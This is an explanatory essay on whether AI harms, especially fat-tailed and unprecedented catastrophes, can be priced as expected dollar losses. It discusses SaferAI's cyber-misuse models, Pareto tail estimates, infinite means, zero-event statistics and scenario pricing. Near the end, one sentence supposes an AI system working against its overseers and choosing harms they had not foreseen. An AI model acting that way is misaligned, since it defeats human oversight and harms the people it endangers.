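# Whether expected-loss monetization works for fat-tailed and irreversible AI harms

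## How an AI harm is turned into an expected dollar loss

Expected-loss monetization is a method for stating a risk as a sum of money. An analyst estimates how often a harmful event happens and how much each occurrence costs on average, then multiplies the two. Insurers use it to work out what a policy is likely to cost them. Regulators use it to weigh the costs of a rule against its benefits, and some researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. Few people would object to using it for small and common harms, such as a chatbot quoting customers the wrong price.

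It is harder to say whether a possible AI catastrophe can also be priced as a probability multiplied by a cost. People in the industry already offer probabilities. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%. There are also proposals for estimating the costs. The US federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that it should do the same for the most severe AI risks.

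### Frequency times severity

Frequency is the average number of harmful events in a period, usually a year. Severity is the size of the loss from an event. Since losses vary, analysts describe severity with a distribution, which gives the probability of each loss size. Expected loss is the probability-weighted average of all possible losses. Monetization means stating a harm in money so that analysts can combine and compare it with other costs and benefits.

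*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) uses a definition of risk that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed in 1981, which has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Expected-loss monetization adds two steps that this definition does not require, expressing the consequences in dollars and multiplying that amount by the likelihood.

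The arithmetic comes from what actuaries call the compound model. Let N be the number of harmful events in a year and let X₁, X₂ and so on be the losses they cause. The year's total is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Both the number of terms and the size of each term are random. Suppose that all the losses follow the same distribution, with a finite mean, and that their sizes do not depend on how many there are. In a year with exactly n events, the average total is then n times the mean severity. Averaging over every possible n gives

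E[S] = E[N] × E[X]

or expected yearly loss equals event rate times mean severity. The independence condition matters. If half of all years bring 10 incidents averaging $20,000 and the other half bring 30 incidents averaging $80,000, the expected loss is $1.3 million, but multiplying the average count by the average of the two severities gives only $1 million.

Practitioners adapt the formula to their purposes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, starts with severity × probability × usage, where usage might be the number of calls customers make to a system. It also notes that public databases of AI incidents rarely if ever give exact dollar costs, so insurers have to rely on private records or the cost of similar incidents that did not involve AI. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates expected annual legal liability by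 multiplying the rate at which a model fails a copyright benchmark by factors for prevalence, enforcement, platform scale and severity. The severity factor alone ranges from roughly $300 to $3 million.

If a company's AI system causes 20 incidents a year at an average cost of $50,000, the expected loss is $1 million a year. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion has the same expected loss, so the two risks would look identical in a ledger.

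The company's ordinary incidents and the disaster both have an expected loss of $1 million a year, but the disaster's yearly losses vary far more. If incidents arrive independently at a steady rate and each costs exactly the average, the company's yearly total has a standard deviation of about $224,000, so in roughly nineteen years out of twenty it will pay between $0.55 million and $1.45 million. For the disaster, the standard deviation is $1 billion, a thousand times the mean. Almost every year costs nothing, and no year costs $1 million. A company that sets aside $1 million annually, plus a modest cushion, can cover the ordinary losses indefinitely. Saving the same amount for the disaster would produce $100 million after a century, one ten-thousandth of the loss.

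The two figures also differ in how much evidence can support them. Ten years of operation would give the company about 200 incidents, enough to estimate the event rate to within about 7%. But ten years without a trillion-dollar disaster would be nearly certain whether the annual chance was one in a million or one in ten thousand, so the company could hardly tell from that record whether its expected loss was $1 million or $100 million a year.

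### SaferAI's method

One of the most detailed methods for doing this calculation for AI comes from SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, which published it in December 2025 together with a study of cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) treats risk as the product of how often a harmful sequence of events begins, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the harm that results. For deliberate misuse, it splits the frequency into the number of actors and the attempts each actor makes per year, then multiplies these by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Splitting the frequency is useful because AI could separately affect how many attackers there are and how often each one strikes.

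*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. Its most fully documented scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, illustrates each of the method's six steps.

To choose scenarios, the team first combined types of attacker, target and attack method, which gave about 560 possibilities. It then narrowed these by asking which were historically common, plausible and likely to change with AI. In the ransomware scenario, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company through a flaw in its public-facing software, copies its files, encrypts its systems and demands payment.

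The team then broke the scenario into parameters. For the probability of success, it used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' behavior into 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to final damage. The attacker must succeed at every tactic in the scenario, so the overall probability is the product of each step's probability, assuming the previous step worked.

The third step sets a baseline for a world where attackers get negligible help from AI. Here the numbers rest on a long chain of judgments. The team began with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services, assumed that 200 were groups of the right size, and cut that figure for target, method and means of entry until about 10 remained. Each group makes about 200 attempts a year. Nine uncertain steps, with success rates between 50% and 90%, multiply out to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery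 and $165,000 in ransom, the latter because roughly 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The result is

10 actors × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This is a product of most likely values, but an expected loss requires means, and the difference matters when ranges are lopsided. The team's range for the number of groups was 1 to 40, with 10 as the most likely value. If 1 and 40 are outer bounds, the averaging formula the team uses elsewhere gives a mean of 13.5.

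In the fourth step, the team looks for key risk indicators, which are measurable facts about an AI system that provide evidence about the parameters. They chose the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. These sometimes relate only loosely to the parameter being estimated. For ransom negotiation, the team conceded that neither benchmark was ideal, but used Cybench because its cryptography tasks provide some evidence about the quality of an attacker's encryption.

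The team then used expert judgment to connect benchmark scores to parameters. They asked how likely criminals with full access to an AI system would be to succeed at a particular step if a given task were the hardest the system could solve. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. This took so much effort that the human experts covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists.

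The last step is a simulation. The team fits a probability distribution to each estimate, then draws one value for every factor from a single expert's distributions and multiplies the values together. It repeats the draw and multiplication many times to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models gave a higher expected loss with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. Losses were higher again for a hypothetical system able to solve everything in both benchmarks. For small-company ransomware, the simulated specialists' estimates put the most likely annual total at $103 million with the 2025 systems, but the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. With the hypothetical system, the most likely total was $196 million and the range $30 million to $2.9 billion. (The $103 million comes from simulation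 and the $102 million baseline from simple multiplication, so their closeness does not mean that AI added nothing.)

The human experts expected AI to raise losses far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Their average was also above the middle half of the simulated outcomes, because a minority of very large losses raised it.

However, the estimates fell for two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the language model's estimate that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the language model's ranges were also often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. Trimming the top of a range lowers the mean, even if the estimate for the typical attack stays the same. An analyst calculating an expected loss therefore needs to take at least as much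 care over the upper end of the range as over the best guess. The team calls the results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Why put a number on it at all?

The best argument for the method is that it puts different risks in a common unit, dollars per year, and this argument does not depend on the accuracy of these early figures. An official can use that unit to compare ransomware with sabotage of a power grid, or AI risks with better-studied risks in other industries. Rating both ransomware and grid sabotage "high" would not help the official divide a budget between them.

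Estimating a risk in numbers also makes the assumptions explicit. A critic who thinks that 20 criminal groups fit the ransomware scenario, not 10, can see that the baseline doubles. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may hold very different views of it without finding out.

Quantified forecasts have the advantage that data can show them to be wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damages. If yearly statistics show no such rise, something in the model needs review. This check works well for ransomware, where new data arrive every year, but badly for a one-in-a-million disaster, because almost any estimate of its probability would predict a decade without one.

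Finally, regulators can enforce a numerical threshold. The methodology paper cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires that failures preventing an aircraft's continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. This rule is a good precedent for estimating probabilities but a weaker one for monetization, because it limits how often a catastrophe may happen without putting a price on it. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic assessment with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. Experience in these industries supports quantification as one part of a safety regime, but AI modelers are still debating how to quantify risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman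 and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to set out open questions.

### Three claims inside one figure

A dollar figure for an AI catastrophe rests on three separate claims, and it is possible to accept one while rejecting the others.

Turning a harm into an expected dollar loss assumes, among other things, that the average loss exists and that someone can estimate it. Some severity distributions have no finite average, and an event without precedent leaves no loss records. SaferAI's simulations avoid infinite averages only because the team fits distributions with an upper limit on losses. The experts' ranges also describe uncertainty about the mean, not the full spread of individual losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates the total when losses are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes become rarer more slowly than exponentially. They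 recommend modeling such tails separately.

Whether money captures what people lose is a separate question. For simplicity, the team behind the cyber study measured every kind of harm in dollars, although they note that attacks on critical infrastructure may kill people. Most of the losses from ransomware have market prices, such as staff time, equipment and lost business. A death has no market price, and human extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

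Expected-loss monetization also treats the average as the right guide to action, though Murray and colleagues recognize that some decision-makers would prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a certain amount. Experts can estimate both. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a small group of respondents considered a scenario in which AI able to create such worms became widely available. Under that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median expected annual damages rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

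Economists have a more general reason to doubt that average money is the right target. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of how good outcomes are, and a dollar does not always do the same amount of good. A common assumption is that utility follows the logarithm of wealth, so losing half of one's wealth is equally bad at any level. A $50,000 loss then does about 140 times as much harm to a household with $100,000 as to one with $10 million, but an expected-dollar calculation counts both losses as $50,000.

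Under the same assumption, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion is worse than a certain loss of $1 million. It is only about half a percent worse for a society with $100 trillion, but about 4.7 times as bad for one with $1.01 trillion, and the ratio grows without limit as the possible loss approaches the society's total wealth. Expected money is therefore a fair substitute for expected utility only when the possible loss is small compared with the wealth of whoever bears it.

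## Loss distributions with unstable or infinite averages

Multiplying an event rate by a mean severity only works if the severity distribution has a finite mean. This is seldom a problem for everyday losses, because the largest is not enormously bigger than the typical one and an analyst can estimate the mean by averaging past records. But for some kinds of loss, a few extreme events outweigh all the others combined. The mean may then depend on events that are not yet in any record, and in the worst cases it is infinite.

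### The Pareto law

The standard model for such losses is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest loss, the probability that a loss X exceeds an amount x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x at or above m

The exponent α is the tail index, which sets how quickly large losses become rare. Raising the loss threshold tenfold divides the probability of exceeding it by 10^α. Losses above $10 million are a hundred times rarer than losses above $1 million if α = 2, but only five times rarer if α = 0.7.

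To get the mean, add up the probability of exceeding x over every x from zero upward. Below m the probability is 1, which contributes m. Above m the sum contributes a further m/(α − 1), provided that α is greater than 1. Together these give

E[X] = αm/(α − 1), for α above 1

If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. We can see why by dividing losses into tenfold bands ($1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on). When α = 1, each band is a tenth as likely as the one below it, but its losses are ten times larger, so each of the infinitely many bands adds the same amount to the mean. When α = 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below it.

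Infinite means can arise from simple operations. Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that dividing 1 by a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 produces a quantity with an infinite mean. This quantity follows the Pareto law with m = 1 and α = 1.

Just above that border, the mean is finite but very sensitive to α. With m = 1, the mean is 2 at α = 2, 6 at α = 1.2 and 11 at α = 1.1, and the worst 1% of events account for about 10%, 46% and 66% of it respectively. Between α = 1.2 and α = 1.1, the median loss rises only from 1.8 to 1.9, so it is hard to tell from typical losses that the mean has nearly doubled.

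Sample averages also tend to be too low. When α = 1.1, the true mean is 11. Half of all samples of 100 losses contain no loss above 92, yet losses above 92 supply about 64% of the mean. The average in those samples is typically around 4. The errors balance out over all possible samples because a few contain a huge loss that raises their average far above 11. But an analyst who has only one sample will usually underestimate the mean.

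When α is 1 or less, any actual record still has a finite average, but that average does not converge as more losses are added. At α = 0.7, each tenfold increase in the number of recorded losses multiplies the typical average by about 2.7. Someone could easily conclude that the risk was getting worse, even though the average rose only because the record grew longer.

### What the measurements show

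Analysts commonly estimate α in one of two ways. The Hill estimator takes the k largest losses, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest loss in that group, and inverts the result. Its standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of k. The other method picks a high threshold and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it. Both methods require the analyst to judge where the tail begins.

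Some of the early evidence comes from banks' operational losses, which are caused by events such as fraud, system failures and mistakes. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, collected data on these losses. Chen and Wang report that Moscadelli's 2004 analysis of the data found tail indices between about 0.7 and 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six were below 1, but only two by a statistically significant margin. Estimates are similar for losses from nuclear accidents (0.6 to 0.7) and earthquakes (0.6 to 1.5).

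Bank regulators have since relied less on this kind of modeling. Basel II let banks set capital for operational losses with their own models, subject to supervisors' approval, but Basel III has moved toward a standardized formula. Internal models still inform stress tests, and they can be badly wrong about extreme losses. *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (2026) found that the standard frequency-and-severity model understated the average loss in the worst 0.005% of cases by about 40%.

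Among losses with a substantial record, cyber losses are the most similar to AI losses, and estimates disagree about whether their mean is finite. Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020) found tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) obtained Hill estimates of the tail index that were mostly below 0.5, and concluded that cyber losses generally have infinite means. They used records from Advisen, a US company that gathers reports of cyber incidents, but only 3,792 of its 132,126 events included both a dollar loss and the company details they needed.

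Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*. They estimated α at 1.24, with a range of 1.21 to 1.26, which implies a finite mean. Their data were 60,985 damages reported in victims' complaints to France's Gendarmerie Nationale, which polices mainly rural areas and the outskirts of cities.

Part of the disagreement arises because the datasets record different kinds of losses. Nearly 97% of the French damages were below €10,000. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) reports that the incidents Eling and Wirfs studied each cost more than $100,000. There is no reason to expect a police record of mostly small cybercrimes to have the same tail as a database of large corporate losses.

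The estimated average also depends on the estimation method, even within one dataset. When Dacorogna and colleagues checked their result with the Hill estimator at the same threshold, they got an α of about 1.04, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.73 to 1.8. Their main estimate implies that losses above €10,000 average about €52,000, while the Hill estimate implies about €260,000. The lower part of the Hill interval implies no finite average.

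Some very low estimates of α reflect small losses more than catastrophes. In *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the Advisen data with many estimators, including some that fit a single power law to every loss in a sector. In the information sector, where the smallest recorded loss was $1, one of these gave α = 0.09. If that were the true distribution, about one loss in seven would exceed $5 billion, but the largest of the sector's 668 recorded losses was $5 billion.

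The same team also tested how far the results depend on a few records. They argue that reported losses of $1 billion or more are often rounded, and that the companies concerned may never pay them in full. When they trimmed the largest losses from the data, even the smallest trim changed the estimated mean from infinite to finite in two sectors, finance and administrative services. They then calculated what a company with $1 billion in wealth would pay for insurance covering up to $100 million per loss. Trimming cut that premium by as much as 86% in finance and 93% in administrative services. In three other sectors it cut the premium by more than 99%, although the tails there often remained heavy. Trimming improves the estimate if the discarded records are wrong, but it removes most of the evidence about the tail if they are right.

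Some researchers measure losses in units other than money. Wheatley and colleagues counted the personal records exposed in US data breaches and found that the tail index α for hacking fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. But the cost of a breach rises less than proportionally with the number of records. They cite one study in which cost grows with the number of records to the power 0.76, and another, which included larger breaches, in which the power is 0.3. If we ignore the scatter in costs, the tail index for dollars is the index for records divided by that power. An α of 0.35 for records then becomes about 0.46 for dollars using the first study and 1.17 using the second, so the mean cost of the same breaches is infinite under the first relationship but finite under the second.

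The choice of curve raises a similar problem. A lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fitted the data on the recent hacks as well as a Pareto distribution with an upper limit.

The newest evidence concerns events that hit many organizations at once. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for incidents with more than one victim. They found over 150, including four that each cost the economy roughly $1 billion or more, such as the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024. A power law was statistically plausible, with an α of about 0.7 to 0.85, meaning that events become five to seven times rarer for each tenfold increase in size. However, they measured size by the number of victims, weighted for the number of claims in each year, because insured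 losses do not reveal the full economic cost. Converting victims to dollars could change α, as it does for data breaches.

These studies suggest that an infinite mean is a serious possibility for cyber losses, but they do not establish it. Even the more reassuring estimates of α fall in a range where a small error changes the mean severalfold.

### Can AI incident data settle it?

No public collection of AI incidents can yet support an estimate of the tail index. The MIT AI Incident Tracker held 1,498 incidents in June 2026 (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*). It rates each incident's severity from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm but gives no dollar losses. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5.

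Ratings rank incidents, but a tail index also depends on how much larger one loss is than another. If each step up the scale meant a tenfold increase in loss, the index would be less than a third of what it would be if each step meant a doubling. Giudici and colleagues therefore use only the order of the ratings. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) faced a similar problem with self-driving vehicles. It weighted incidents by severity using the database's field for overall national-security impact, listed the limitations of doing so, and called for standardized severity scales.

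Dollar figures for every incident would help, but they would not be enough to show whether the mean loss is finite. Chen and Wang suggest basing a Hill estimate on roughly the top 1% to 5% of a sample. The top 5% of 1,498 incidents is about 75. If the true α were 1, 75 incidents would give a 95% margin of error of about ±0.23, which is too wide to distinguish a comfortably finite mean from an infinite one. Narrowing the margin to ±0.1 would take about 380 tail events, or about 7,700 incidents in total. Even then, the process that produces the incidents would have to stay the same while the technology changed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that actuarial tables for AI will go out of date quickly.

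For now, analysts borrow loss data and distributions from other fields. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checks its severity scale against publicly documented losses from software failures and cyberattacks, which range from small customer-service disputes to billion-dollar disruptions of payment systems. It does not infer how often AI agents will cause claims. Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts with a known distribution from a comparable activity, such as mechanical warehouse picking, and adds a small probability ε that the outcome comes from a heavy-tailed distribution instead. Experts choose ε and the heaviness of the tail. If they choose a tail with α at or below 1, the overall mean is infinite for any ε above zero. The experts' choices therefore determine whether the expected loss is finite, regardless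 of the borrowed data.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes assessing the tail of the loss distribution directly through red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail as badly as possible. It argues that if a system does not carry out unauthorized transactions under sustained attack, an insurer can rule out much of the tail. Red teaming provides useful evidence about a single deployment, but testers find only the failures they manage to provoke, and the worst losses may come from thousands of deployments failing together.

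### Perrier's threshold argument

Theory might give a reason to expect heavy tails even without data. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) offers one based on the mathematics of systems that change abruptly at a critical point. Its model has a control parameter, which could stand for computing power or the intensity of attacks on a system's safeguards. Below a critical value, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a harmful state, and the loss depends on how extreme that state is. Because the parameter varies at random, there is always some chance of it crossing the critical value.

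According to the main theorem, a loss is greater than y when the parameter exceeds its critical value by more than some margin, and this margin shrinks to zero as y grows. But then the chance of a loss greater than y would never fall below the chance that the parameter exceeds its critical value, no matter how large y became. This is impossible for a finite loss. The proof then derives a margin that increases with y, which contradicts the theorem's assumption.

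The first of two ways to repair the model is to make the loss grow with the overshoot, say as the overshoot to the power s. If the overshoot has a Pareto tail with index a, the loss has one with index a/s, so the heavy tail comes from the overshoot. A threshold can even thin the tail. In Perrier's working example, the harmful state grows with the square root of the overshoot, so a loss proportional to that state would have twice the overshoot's tail index. If the overshoot follows a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal, the loss has no Pareto tail.

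In the second version, the loss is unlimited at the threshold and falls off beyond it as 1 divided by the overshoot to the power s. This turns ordinary randomness into a Pareto tail with index 1/s, so the mean is infinite when s is 1 or more. But it also means that a system barely past the threshold does more damage than one far past it. Perrier presents no data and no example of an AI system that behaves this way. Abrupt changes in AI systems could still cause very large losses, but this argument does not show that those losses follow a Pareto law, and it gives no value for α.

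### The reply that wealth is finite

Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models against the objection that the world contains a finite amount of money, so neither a financial loss nor the average loss can be infinite. They accept that the amount of money is finite, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit observed losses better, and warn that putting an upper bound on the distribution can give varying or misleading results.

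The Pareto law shows how much the results can vary. In the table below, the smallest loss is $1 million, and any loss above the cap counts as equal to the cap. When α is not equal to 1, the mean with a cap of M is

m + m × [(M/m)^(1−α) − 1]/(1 − α)

| Tail index α | Mean with no cap | Mean with a $1 trillion cap | Mean with a $1 quadrillion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | infinite | $626 million | $9.95 billion |
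| 0.7 | infinite | $208 million | $1.67 billion |
| 1.0 | infinite | $14.8 million | $21.7 million |
| 1.24 | $5.2 million | $5.0 million | $5.1 million |
| 2.0 | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

At α = 0.7, the average loss is finite only if losses are capped, and its size depends on the cap. Raising the cap from $1 trillion to $1 quadrillion makes the average eight times larger but leaves the median at $2.7 million.

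Loss records would rarely help to choose between the two caps. At α = 0.7, about one loss in 16,000 reaches $1 trillion, so 94% of samples of 1,000 losses would contain none that large. Yet under the lower cap, those losses account for 30% of the mean. The objection is therefore mathematically correct but gives an analyst little help, because anyone who reports $208 million as the expected loss has to justify $1 trillion as the largest possible loss.

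The same problem can arise unnoticed in simulations that, like SaferAI's, cap losses. To forecast hacking in 2018, Wheatley and colleagues explicitly assumed that no breach could exceed 10 billion records, and they expected that maximum to grow as organizations stored more data.

### When an expected loss remains usable

A cap helps much more when it is known and not far above ordinary losses. Suppose a contract limits a company's liability to $10 million per incident, and the smallest incident costs $1 million. The company's mean loss is $4.8 million at α = 0.6 and $2.8 million at α = 1.24. Under a $1 trillion cap, the same two values of α give means that differ by a factor of 125. The $100 million limit in the insurance example of Peters and colleagues did much less to stabilize the premium, partly because it was hundreds or thousands of times the median loss. A liability limit also stabilizes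 only the company's own expected loss. Victims or the public bear any loss above the limit, and an analyst working for a government would still have to count it.

Expected loss is also workable when the evidence puts α well above 1. Lowering α from 2 to 1.9 raises the mean by about 6%, while lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 raises it by 83%. The variance is still infinite at α = 2, so averages converge slowly, but more data bring the estimate closer to the true mean. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends quoting figures for the tail only where the loss distribution is defensible, and otherwise using stress scenarios and bounds.

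Some decisions don't depend on the shape of the tail. If two policies would leave the risk of extreme losses unchanged, an analyst can compare them on the smaller losses alone. And if one policy makes losses of every size less likely than the other does, it is safer even when both have infinite means and therefore can't be ranked by expected loss.

The tail can still affect whether a safeguard is worth buying if the safeguard is expensive. Suppose one would prevent five of the ten incidents an industry suffers each year, without changing how severe the rest are. At $5 million a year, it would be worth buying on every row of the table, since even at α = 2 it would save $10 million a year. At $5 billion a year, it would be worth buying only if α were about 0.7 or lower and the cap were $1 quadrillion.

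## Estimating the odds and size of catastrophes that have not happened

Analysts can average past cyber losses, although the records are patchy. For an unprecedented AI catastrophe, they have no past losses or events to work from, only a number of years in which it did not happen, so they have to estimate both the event rate and the severity from other sources.

### What an empty record shows

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability p every year and the years are independent. The chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is roughly

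p = 3/n

A higher rate is still possible, but it would produce a record with no events less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that surgeons use it before they call a technique safe because it has not yet harmed a patient. Drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

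After 30 years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 10% a year. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, its expected loss could be anywhere from near zero to $1 trillion a year. Lowering the bound on the rate to one in a million a year would take three million years without a catastrophe.

An analyst who needs a single figure might use the observed frequency, which is zero, but *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites earlier work that found this inadequate for anyone who wants to avoid risk. The cautious alternative is to use the upper bound, but Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that this can cause problems in later calculations. Suppose an analyst lists ten catastrophes, none of which has happened in 30 years,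 and assigns each its upper bound of 10% a year. Together, these rates imply one catastrophe a year on average, which would make the chance of 30 years without one about one in ten trillion. The upper bound for all ten combined is also 10% a year, because none of them happened in those 30 years.

Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior (a distribution expressing the analyst's initial beliefs) and updates it on the record. When the record contains no events, the prior mostly determines the estimate. A prior that treats every yearly probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives an average of 3.1% after 30 years without a catastrophe, or an expected loss of $313 billion a year for the $10 trillion catastrophe. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, gives 1.6%, or $161 billion. A prior that averages one in a thousand and carries as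 much weight as a thousand years of data gives $9.7 billion, slightly below the $10 billion it implied before the update.

Engineers have the same difficulty with robots. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) deals with major failures so rare that each is effectively unique. Its method requires only a few bounds on the prior, which are easier to justify than a complete distribution, but someone still has to supply them.

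All these calculations assume a constant rate. The textbook *Statistics for Business* lists a constant probability among the conditions for the rule of three, and a fast-changing technology is unlikely to meet that condition. If the risk doubled every year as AI systems improved, 30 years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a current rate as high as about 1.5 a year, fifteen times the bound for a constant rate, because nearly all the useful evidence would come from the last few years. Better safeguards could also have lowered the rate, in which case the usual bound would be too high.

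### Pricing written scenarios

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose writing scenarios of invented catastrophes to make up for the lack of historical data. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined in enough detail to analyze, and those that nobody has thought of. People who study only the past tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. The scenarios are meant to move catastrophes from the third group into the second before they happen.

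The proposal is modeled on the hypothetical terrorist attacks that US insurers already have to price under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. In one, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and releases 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometers northeast. Insurers have to estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims.

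Carpenter and colleagues would have an agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a nonprofit, write similar scenarios about AI. One of their examples is a terrorist who uses an AI chemistry model to make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 people on the New York subway. The agency sends each scenario to underwriters, the specialists who assess and price risks for insurers. They estimate its probability over a given period and the loss if it occurs, while continuing to update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened. The agency then combines the two groups:

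expected loss = (rate × mean loss, observed events) + (rate × mean loss, imagined events)

It publishes the result along with the scenario and begins another, for as long as a further round seems worth its cost.

The terrorism program is only a partial precedent, because insurers estimate how much an attack would cost them but not how likely it is, which is harder to estimate. A bomb exploding at the exact corner and minute given in the Atlanta scenario has practically no chance of happening, so underwriters would have to judge how often something of that kind happens anywhere. The agency would also have to make sure that its scenarios did not overlap, or it would count some losses twice.

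To show what the scenarios add, the paper compares this process with an analyst who relies on history and notices each imagined risk only with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is too low by

(1 − π) × rate × mean loss

where the rate and mean loss are those of the imagined events. Suppose the imagined events have a yearly rate of 0.1% and a mean loss of $1 trillion, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. An analyst with a one-in-five chance of noticing them would miss $800 million of it.

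This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the paper measures the shortfall against the scenario-based estimate. It allows for random errors in the underwriters' loss figures, but in the main comparison those errors cancel out on average. The underwriters could instead have set the rate ten times too high, and decades could pass without an event that exposed the mistake. The true expected loss would then be $100 million, not the scenario-based estimate of $1 billion, and the other analyst's average of $200 million would be much closer.

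Carpenter and colleagues guard against exaggerated fears mainly by separating the people who write the scenarios from those who price them, so that underwriters are free to give a frightening story a tiny probability. This should help against vivid but implausible scenarios, but it would not correct a bias that the underwriters themselves share.

The mathematics also assumes a finite mean loss, which rules out the fattest tails, those of Pareto losses with a tail index α of 1 or less. It further assumes that losses have a moment-generating function, the average of e^(sZ), where Z is the loss and s is any number. This average is finite for even a small positive s only if large losses become rare at least exponentially fast, and no fat-tailed distribution meets that condition. The formula for the shortfall holds without this second assumption. But the paper's companion result about variance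 requires α above 2 for Pareto losses, and the main estimates of α for cyber losses are all below 1.3.

Any finite list of scenarios with finite losses produces a finite total. But if severity has an infinite mean, that total depends heavily on the largest scenario included, just as the mean of a capped Pareto distribution depends on the cap.

The model leaves out some other features of AI risk, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. In the model, catastrophes occur independently, but the discovery of a new software flaw could set off a series of attacks. An AI system working against its overseers might also favor kinds of harm they had not imagined. The estimate would omit those harms no matter how many scenarios the agency wrote.

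### Asking experts directly

Analysts can also ask experts for probabilities without writing detailed scenarios. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 272 AI experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

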